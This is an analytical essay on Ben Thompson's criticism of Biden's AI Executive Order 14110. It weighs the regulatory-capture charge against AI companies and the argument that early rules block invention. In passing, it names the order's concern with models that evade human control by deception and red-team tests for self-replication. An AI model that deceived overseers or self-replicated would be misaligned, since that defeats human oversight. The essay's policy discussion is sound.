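# Ben Thompson's criticism of Biden's AI executive order and of regulatory capture

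## The executive order and the essay written against it

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most extensive directive on artificial intelligence that a United States president had yet issued. Two days later the technology analyst Ben Thompson attacked it in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that the companies then leading in AI had spread alarm that served their own interests, and that the order resulted from "the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture" in the industry's history. Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry shapes the rules, or the regulators, to serve itself rather than the public. He also argued that officials cannot usefully write rules for an invention before anyone knows what people will do with it.

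Thompson has written Stratechery since 2013, after jobs at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. According to the newsletter's *About* page, the weekly articles are free, subscribers pay for three further updates a week, and subscriptions provide the vast majority of his income. He holds no individual shares in the companies he covers. He writes about business strategy, and explains what technology companies do by what they have to gain or lose. He read the order the same way, starting with who stood to profit.

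### From ChatGPT to the order

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next year AI became an urgent matter in Washington. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for researchers and executives to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 people had signed when Roose (2023) reported the news in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement proposes no law, agency or licence.

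On 26 October 2023 Thompson published an interview about American limits on chip exports to China with Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Allen gave two reasons for Washington's new urgency about AI: ChatGPT and the extinction statement. He found the statement's effect on Washington "really difficult to overstate", because officials pay attention when chief executives compare their own product to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote the following week that this answer had alarmed him. Biden had signed the order by then, and Thompson presented it as what the statement's signatories had gained from it.

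Allen is well placed to describe the mood among officials, but the remark describes only that mood, and parts of the order draw on earlier work. Biden's order cites three earlier documents as work to build on. One is his own executive order of February 2023 on racial equity. The other two concern AI: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the government's standards institute issued in January 2023. The extinction statement may well have sped up the order and made its security provisions more prominent, but it is a poor explanation for the long passages on discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy.

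### What Biden ordered

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It creates no new powers, so its drafters have to find existing laws that support it. Biden's AI order ran to about 20,000 words, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center judged in *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it drew on "the outer bounds of existing statutory authorities".

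The order's firmest demand on private companies rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model falls under the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

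Such a company had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how the holder secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the standards institute had written guidance for these tests, the company had to report the results of any it had already run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

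Which models counted depended on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The general threshold was 10^26 operations in training, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10^23. Anyone, including individuals, who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster was defined as machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Biden told the Commerce Department to replace all these provisional figures with its own technical conditions and to keep those up to date.

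Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for the order's cloud computing rules. This route was slower because the Commerce Department first had to propose regulations, which would not bind anyone until it made them final. The regulations would require American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

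Most of the remaining text assigned tasks to federal agencies. The standards institute had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies in charge of critical infrastructure were to assess AI risks in their sectors every year, the Treasury was to report on banks' cybersecurity, and the Defense Department was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Other passages covered labelling AI-generated content and speeding up visas for AI specialists. Section 4.6 ordered a public consultation on models with "widely available" weights, now usually called open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The order said these models offered substantial benefits to innovation but also posed substantial security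 risks, and it restricted none of them.

The order left out three things that critics feared or that some safety advocates wanted: licences for developers, official approval before a model's training or release, and new liability for the harm a model might do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours strict controls on advanced AI, collected responses to the order in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023) and found neither licensing nor liability in the text. His collection quotes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour open models. They also noted the absence of licensing, and on balance they thought the order was good news for openness.

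Some provisions do call for steps toward binding rules. After the Department of Homeland Security added the risk framework to its guidelines for critical infrastructure, other officials were to take steps "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". A report on weapons risks was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of certain models. The text gave readers grounds to expect binding rules within a few years, though those rules would still have needed a further decision by an agency or Congress.

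### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A rough estimate shows who was near the general threshold. It assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip on which laboratories trained many of their largest models at the time, delivers about 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Real figures vary with the software, the numerical precision and the contract.

- Operations per chip-hour: 4×10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44×10^18
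- Chip-hours needed: 10^26 ÷ (1.44×10^18) ≈ 70 million
- Cost at $2 an hour: about $140 million

A company with 25,000 of these chips would need to run them nonstop for nearly four months. The price covers the computing for one successful training run and leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

The founder of the start-up Playground AI, in a reaction that Mowshowitz collected, gave a much larger estimate of 414 million H100-hours, which would cost more than $800 million at the same price. That estimate implies about 6.7×10^13 operations a second, roughly the chip's speed with 32-bit numbers, but developers train large models mostly with shorter numbers, which the chip handles far faster. Seventy million hours is therefore more realistic. Samuel Hammond, an economist who welcomed the threshold, pointed out that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, and cited a forecast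 that the threshold might not constrain developers until after 2025.

A small company could afford to train a model that reaches the biological threshold. That threshold is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, which on the same assumptions would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost $140,000. Mowshowitz says the reporting duties fall only on "a few giant corporations", which is true for general models but too sweeping for biological ones. Katie Link, who worked on AI for health care at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, liked much of the order's biosecurity work but worried about its effect on biological research and open science.

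### "Registered and approved"

Thompson comments on this only in parentheses. He writes that much attention has gone to the order's "ultra-specific limits on model sizes and attributes", and that "you can exceed those limits if you are registered and approved", a process he says best suits large established companies.

The first half of that is fair, because a duty to report models and clusters does produce something like a register, and other critics used the same word. The second half is wrong. A company that passed 10^26 operations had to describe what it was doing and hand over its test results, and could then carry on. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to refuse, and a bad test result had no further consequences under that section. The order also let a company go as far past the threshold as it could afford, so the threshold was not a limit in the ordinary sense.

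The slip matters to the argument because a permit requirement can burden a newcomer far more than a reporting requirement. An agency that grants permits can delay a rival, ask for more evidence or refuse, and a firm with a large legal department will cope with that better than a start-up. A report takes some staff time, a small expense next to $140 million of computing. Thompson also writes in the essay that the order goes "far beyond setting up a commission or study" and "straight to proscription", although most of what Biden did in the order was commission studies. Thompson repeated the description that December in *The 2023 Stratechery Year in Review*, where he summed up the essay's target as an "executive order proscribing AI development".

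The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who also opposed the thresholds, made a more careful version of the complaint that same week. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he conceded that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source". He objected to where the rules were heading, because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller firms each year, and because governments tend to add to reporting requirements once they exist. This is a forecast about later rules, and the passages on mandates lend it some support. Biden could have ruled out that possibility but did not, whereas President Donald Trump did so in an AI order of 2 June 2026, which states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identifies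 this clause as the most important in the document.

Thompson leaves the clause-by-clause reading of the order to Steven Sinofsky's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), quoting two long passages from it and fully endorsing its conclusion. Sinofsky, who once ran the Windows division at Microsoft, goes through the text section by section and argues mainly that the government was regulating problems that did not yet exist. He reproduces the paragraph with the thresholds word for word, but then treats the numbers as a "hard-coded limit" on what engineers may build, without explaining that crossing them triggers a report. Thompson's bracketed remark is closer to Sinofsky's account than to the order itself.

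### What became of it

The agencies met many of their deadlines. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report information about them, including test results. In July the standards institute published its guidance on generative AI, and the Commerce Department delivered its report on open-weight models. In October Biden signed the national security memorandum that the order had called for.

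The Commerce Department published its draft rule for cloud providers in January 2024. In September it published a second draft rule, which would have made the reporting by model developers and cluster owners quarterly. Neither rule was final when Biden left office, so the permanent reporting system that critics and supporters had argued over never took effect.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation is one of many in Executive Order 14148, at section 2(ggg), according to the notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. It did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under Biden's order, so three days later Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which directed senior officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Sinofsky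 had complained in 2023 that new presidents habitually revoke their predecessors' orders on the first day, and that nobody can build anything on such rules.

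## Did AI companies seek regulation to protect their lead?

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can give an industry things that are hard to get in the market, such as subsidies, fixed prices and control over who may enter. The industry usually wins politically because each firm has a lot at stake, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it.

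Later scholars widened the definition of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, companies can also capture policy by getting rules weakened. A rule that favours large firms does not count unless industry influence produced it.

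The charge against the AI companies combines three claims that need separate evidence: the rules benefit incumbents (companies already established in the market), incumbents sought the rules for that reason, and incumbents wrote them. Thompson argues for the first two in his 2023 Stratechery essay but says almost nothing about who wrote the order. He also approvingly quotes a passage from Sinofsky that describes a document assembled from many constituencies' requests, with "no clear owner".

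Thompson starts from a rule about witnesses. Bill Gates blamed an antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in phones, and Thompson takes this as a reminder to examine the motives of anyone with a stake in the story. He then applies the rule to the extinction statement. His argument has three premises:

1. Regulation locks in incumbents.
2. Among the large technology companies, signatures on the statement track market position.
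3. The signers say they fear the technology, yet they keep building it.

Thompson first states the charge of regulatory capture as a conditional ("if you accept the premise") and calls the exercise an "ultra-cynical analysis". By the end of the essay he states it as fact, though he never argues for it in between.

### Do rules lock in incumbents?

Stigler's reasoning fits best where officials decide which companies may operate, and Biden's order didn't give them that power. Its general reporting requirement applied only to training runs costing about $140 million or more. That exempted nearly all small firms outside biology, so the burden fell on the leading companies rather than their challengers.

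Andrew Ng objected that cheaper computing would shrink this exemption. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run at the threshold would cost about $35 million after five years and just under $9 million after ten. A well-funded start-up could pay either sum. Officials could have preserved the exemption by raising the threshold, as the order allowed, so Ng's objection holds only if they did not.

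Thompson assumes that regulation favours large companies, and economists have measured that effect in privacy law. In May 2018 the European Union began to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers firms of every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

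Regulation can evidently favour large companies, at least for a while. But the GDPR was hard on small vendors because it applied so broadly, whereas the threshold in Biden's order spared smaller developers. Benefiting from a regulation is also weak evidence that a company wanted it, since American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR before some of them gained from it.

### What the signatures show

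Thompson counted 30 signatories from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft and 81 from Google. He found none from Apple or Amazon and only two, both junior, from Meta. In his view, the number and seniority of signatories match each company's standing. OpenAI led and Anthropic came second, while Microsoft was making money from models it did not control. Meta was publishing its models and hoped to profit from what others built with them, so alarm about AI did not serve its interests.

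The raw counts do not match that ranking. More of the signatories came from Google than from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft combined, although Thompson describes Google as slow to release products. He says a slow company gains when everyone is cautious. But then self-interest could explain any company's signature, since leaders could sign to keep their lead and laggards could sign to slow the leaders down.

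Adjusting for company size strengthens Thompson's argument, because signing was far more common at OpenAI, which was in the lead, than at the two larger companies. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees that autumn, and about one in 26 had signed. The rate was about one in 2,250 at Google's parent company, which had some 182,000 employees, and about one in 32,000 at Microsoft.

Samuel Hammond, the economist who had welcomed the order's threshold, explained the same pattern differently. In his account, some companies believed early in scaling, the idea that ever larger models trained with ever more computing would become very powerful. That belief led them to invest before others did, which gave them their lead, and also gave them a reason to worry. The pattern could therefore arise without any plan to handicap rivals.

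The count alone does not settle whether Hammond or Thompson is right, but the chronology favours Hammond. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post of March 2015, Sam Altman called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He did not co-found OpenAI until that December, so he had no lead to protect when he wrote the post. Thompson could fairly answer that Altman also hoped in the post that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", so he already wanted to favour some developers over others.

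The tally also omits the academics, who are least likely to have a commercial motive. Yoshua Bengio works at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Their signatures aren't evidence about Altman's motives, but people with no model to sell had reached the same view. The statement also doesn't ask for any particular rule, so signing it would be an indirect way to get one that hurts competitors.

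### Why the signers keep building

Thompson writes that the signers are apparently not concerned enough to "stop their work". Critics raised the same objection when more than a thousand employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter in July 2026 asking for the means to slow development if that became necessary. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected the hostile reactions, including Sinofsky's parody, "Please government, stop the very work I am doing".

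The laboratories answer that if one company withdrew, it would leave the work to less careful rivals. Fortune (2026), reporting on the letter, cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down alone. The laboratories therefore want government-backed rules that bind every company at once and allow outsiders to verify a slowdown. This is a collective-action problem. Fishermen can sincerely want a quota while they all keep fishing. But a company cynically seeking to protect its lead would also keep building and call for rules, so the behaviour Thompson points to fits both motives.

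The programmer Robert O'Callahan, one of the signers, answers the capture charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He writes that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that he believes the signers he knows are sincere. His testimony is useful evidence about employees, but less so about their employers. OpenAI endorsed the letter too, but in its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the company places the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

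Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, is unsure whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than its rivals. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he is confident only that a company that does this has a greater duty to do everything it can to change those circumstances. His standard suggests judging the companies' sincerity by what they give up to slow the race rather than by whether they stop altogether. So far they have given up little. In late November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

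### What policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, shortly after Biden's order, with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

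| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academia: funding and shaping research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media | 7 |

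The experts saw plenty of industry influence, but most feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so they were not yet aiming to use regulation to keep out competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not consider American AI policy captured at that stage.

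Seventeen interviews with outsiders cannot establish what executives privately want, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through people they knew. The results still count against treating a wish to keep out competitors as the obvious explanation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may have a subtler motive, wanting the law to require what it already does so that it avoids new costs while competitors have to catch up.

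Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, including those by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Thompson's rule about self-interested witnesses also applies to these accusers.

### What the companies asked for

The best evidence for Thompson's view is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, which Thompson's essay doesn't mention. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. Licensing controls entry, which Stigler expected an industry to want. Altman also asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source developers, but the agency could have lowered its threshold later.

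OpenAI did not press for licensing for long. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a powerful model's release would be "disastrous." OpenAI was a much richer incumbent by then, so on Thompson's theory it should have wanted such a requirement more.

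In 2024, AI companies had an actual bill to support or oppose when California's legislature passed SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It required safety plans and a means of shutting a model down, and it let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove much of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they made changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trained large models, supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

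A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as compliant. This is consistent with the former staffer's suggestion, since Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework since 2023 and the law required its competitors to do the same.

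In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That answered most of the complaint about start-ups, although the exemption covers only the law's heavier duties. The law could still give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, Google or Meta.

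The companies split again over Trump's order of 2 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly supported it, but Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly opposed an earlier version. Musk and Zuckerberg each control a company with billions to spend on computing, so if regulation reliably protected companies of that size, both men should have welcomed it.

### Did incumbents write the rules?

There is little evidence that AI companies wrote Biden's order. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models and share information about risks. The order later turned part of these commitments into a reporting requirement. One of Wei's interviewees worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, and that seems to have happened here.

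That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND, a research institute, had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. (Wei held a RAND fellowship, a possible conflict of interest for that study.) These ties connect the order to an incumbent, but only loosely, and they don't show that a company dictated the text.

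A much clearer case of a company drafting legislation came in October 2026, when the press obtained a draft federal bill from Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that it had given the text to a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his explanation that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals in legislative language. Companies often supply draft text, and Congress has not passed this bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. His objection was that the rules would be too weak, which is the danger most of Wei's experts feared.

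### How Thompson's account of motive changed

By June 2026 Thompson no longer thought the alarm was a pretence, at least at Anthropic. When Anthropic launched its model Fable, it had decided to make the model secretly less useful to anyone using it to develop rival frontier models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes Thompson's newsletter of 10 June, in which Thompson calls the restriction a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision", although Anthropic's employees and supporters see it as a regrettable safety measure.

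Five days later he expanded the point in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). The essay describes several things Anthropic did, or Thompson expected it to do, in the name of safety, and shows what the company gains from each. Anthropic had begun to keep all Fable usage data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised no retention. It said this would help it catch people bypassing the model's safeguards and that it would not train on the data. Thompson expected it to train on the data eventually, because the data is so valuable. He also expected Anthropic to restrict direct access to its models and sell finished products instead, which would bring it closer to users and let it replace other software companies. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn the secret restriction and said it would openly pass such requests to a weaker model.

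Thompson argues that Anthropic's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In his view, the company believes that it alone takes the danger seriously enough, which helps it attract researchers and excuse aggressive decisions. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving choices as good for users and is often right. He both respects and fears this combination of belief and advantage, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

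This argument is better than the one from 2023, which relied on a list of signatures. It rests on specific decisions with identifiable gains, and it doesn't assume that the company is secretly hypocritical. But almost all the gains come from Anthropic's own product policies. The essay shows that a sincere company can use safety to its commercial advantage, but leaves open whether Anthropic got a government to use safety for the company's benefit. That same week, the government had used export controls to force Fable off the market, and Anthropic was in Washington trying to reverse the decision.

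In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that commercial competition can make AI's dangers worse. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. Reed Albergotti offered a commercial interpretation in his Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), writing that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

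In 2023, Thompson treated the advantage that regulation would give AI companies as a reason to doubt their concern about safety. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he writes that he believes concern about safety motivates the proposal, and that the proposal would also solve several problems for the leading laboratories. He calls these problems overhangs. They have built up because models improve so quickly, so slower progress would reduce them.

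Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also takes Amodei's concern seriously but thinks it changes little. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concern and financial interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei compared his evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Thompson takes much the same view of the company's mixed motives, but he rejects any regulatory regime for intelligence.

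## Does regulating before harms appear block invention?

Thompson's other argument against the order would hold even if every company were sincere. He argues that nobody can know in advance what people will do with a new technology, so officials who write rules early will aim them at the wrong things. He bases this argument on how Microsoft lost the phone market.

### Gates, Jobs and the phone

Bill Gates complained in a 2019 interview that the antitrust lawsuit had distracted him, and said Microsoft was only three months late with a release for a Motorola phone. Thompson flatly rejects this explanation in his Stratechery essay. Microsoft launched the first version of Windows Mobile in 2000, eight years before the first Android phone. Thompson thinks it failed because Gates saw the phone as an accessory to the PC, so Microsoft built a smaller version of Windows with a Start button and, by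 2003, the same wallpaper as Windows XP.

At the D5 technology conference in May 2007, a month before the iPhone went on sale, the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Bill Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates expected navigation, payments, phone and camera to merge eventually, but thought people would still want a larger device for much else. Jobs said "I don't know", explaining that five years earlier he would not have thought of putting maps on a phone. Five years after the interview, smartphones were outselling PCs two to one. Gates had correctly predicted the functions that would merge, but not that the phone would matter more than the larger device.

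Thompson takes three rules from Jobs's answer and turns each into a charge against the Biden administration.

| Rule for innovation | Charge against the administration |
|---|---|
| Accept that the future is unknown | It assumed AI was dangerous and barely mentioned the benefits |
| Expect people to keep inventing new uses | It could picture lost jobs but not new industries |
| Edit after the invention, not before | It claimed a say in the outcome of a technology few of its members understood |

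He does allow a role for regulation, as a blunt instrument for use after the invention.

The story supports humility about forecasts and is a good reason to distrust a witness who lost billions, but it isn't a case of regulation stopping an invention. Gates's version would have been one, and Thompson rejects it. It does help Thompson's case that a mistaken federal rule would bind every company at once, whereas Apple and Google were free to bet against Gates. But Microsoft and its shareholders bore most of the losses from Gates's error, while the harm may fall on strangers if a developer wrongly judges its model to be safe.

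The iPhone itself needed authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission before it could go on sale in the United States, as do other devices that transmit by radio. When Jobs unveiled the phone in January 2007, he said Apple was announcing it early because approval would take months and he didn't want the commission to reveal it first. The commission checked for interference and for the radio energy a user would absorb. Neither depends on what people do with the phone, so the commission did not have to foresee maps or ride-hailing apps. The order's red-team tests were partly like these checks, since they measured what a model could do.

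Thompson's complaint that the order gave AI's benefits only "the briefest of hand waves" is exaggerated. Besides the visa provisions, Biden called for a pilot programme to give researchers computing power and data, and for more grants for AI research in health care and climate. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), Mowshowitz thought the immigration changes were substantive but expected little from the competition measures.

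### Did light regulation build the internet?

Thompson cites the internet as evidence that leaving technology alone works. He recalls a tweet in which Senator Amy Klobuchar celebrated a bill aimed at companies worth more than $550 billion, all of them technology companies. He points out that the five most valuable companies in 1991 were General Electric, Exxon, Walmart, Coca-Cola and Merck. General Electric led with $88 billion, and IBM, at $31 billion, was the only technology company in the top ten.

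The list shows how badly anyone in 1991 would have forecast the next thirty years, but not why technology companies grew. Thompson says he is not claiming that the lack of regulation caused the growth, only that he is "exceptionally skeptical" that more regulation would have produced more of it. In 2000, the European Union also gave online services broad protection from liability, but no internet company of comparable size grew up there.

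Thompson credits one law, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it before Google or Facebook existed, so it was an early rule that helped, though it restrained plaintiffs rather than companies. Klobuchar's bill came decades later and targeted established giants, which is the stage when editing should begin under Thompson's third rule.

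The government did intervene heavily against one technology company, Microsoft, in those years. The Justice Department sued in 1998, accusing the company of using Windows to crush the rival browser Netscape. A settlement that a court approved in 2002 barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software and required it to share the technical information such software needed to work with Windows.

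Defenders of antitrust law, including the legal scholar Tim Wu, argue that the case against Microsoft helped Google grow. Most people then reached Google through Microsoft's browser, so Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine, but fear of another lawsuit may have held it back. In 2007, after Google complained, Microsoft agreed to let users of Windows Vista choose a rival's program for searching their own computers. But this claim about what might have happened calls for as much caution as Gates's. Microsoft did not launch a web search engine built on its own technology until 2005, when Google already led the market. It may simply have misjudged search, as Thompson says it misjudged phones.

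At the least, a major lawsuit against the industry's most powerful company did not stop the industry from growing. But the lawsuit was after-the-fact regulation of a product already in use, so it is weak evidence about the effects of earlier rules.

### Imaginary limits and a real one

Sinofsky makes the historical case mostly with hypotheticals. He asks where computing would be if officials in the 1970s had capped the speed of microprocessors to protect people who did arithmetic for a living, or had limited how many computers could join a network. In another scenario, only IBM may build large databases, under rules that IBM helped write. He also imagines regulators limiting spreadsheets to 255 rows, unaware that the number came from a processor that would be out of date in five years.

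These examples show well how a number chosen early can become outdated. But they are made up, and each involves a prohibition or a heavy burden, whereas Biden's threshold required a report.

One of them resembles what actually happened more than Sinofsky suggests. The United States long restricted exports of computers above a set speed. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the limit for dozens of countries, and Apple ran an ad showing it surrounded by tanks. The government soon raised the limit. The episode is a precedent for both Andrew Ng's worry about fixed thresholds and the remedy of raising them.

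Sinofsky's best real case is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. For much of the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Exporters generally had to settle for keys of 40 bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries a billion a second gets through them all in 18 minutes.
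- A 128-bit key, which American customers could use, has 2^128. The same machine would need about 10^22 years.

In 1995 a French computer scientist used idle workstations to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days. The US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. Sinofsky overstates the policy when he describes an effort to "temporarily ban encryption", because Americans could always use strong encryption within the United States.

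The episode still supports Thompson's second rule, that people keep finding new uses for inventions. Officials thought of encryption as a weapon, underestimated how much ordinary commerce would need it, and left foreign customers with weak protection for years. But encryption was hardly a new invention with unknown uses, since armies had relied on codes for centuries. The controls, which worked through licences and a hard cap, slowed secure online commerce without preventing it. A duty to report would have slowed it much less.

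### Do reporting rules grow?

Mowshowitz, who read the whole order, replies that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". The closest thing to a restriction he found was a plan for safeguards on the supply of synthetic biological materials.

Opponents answer that reporting requirements grow over time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of a "death by a thousand cuts" as agencies gradually turned voluntary guidelines into binding rules. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 is a strong precedent for this fear. It only requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, but by the 2010s the average full statement ran to more than 600 pages and took four and a half years.

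Those statements grew largely because a project's opponents can sue over an inadequate one, so agencies write defensively. Biden's order did not let outsiders sue this way because, like most executive orders, it contains a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government. That removes the main cause of growth in the environmental case, though an agency could still have asked for more on its own.

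Mowshowitz concedes that regulation generally tends to ratchet up, and he calls the order a prelude to possible later rules. Anyone who wanted no AI regulation therefore had good reason to object while the requirements were still light, because a reporting system is easier to stop before agencies have built it. But applied without limit, this reasoning would rule out any official inquiry into any technology.

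*Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run*, an early 2024 commentary in International Policy Digest, makes the opposite forecast. It argues that officials who know little about an industry write broad and clumsy rules, so early reports and more technical staff should lead to narrower ones. This is plausible, but a better-informed agency may also find more to regulate. Trump revoked the order before events could test either forecast, though the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports was a small sign of growing regulation.

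### "Already trivially accomplished"

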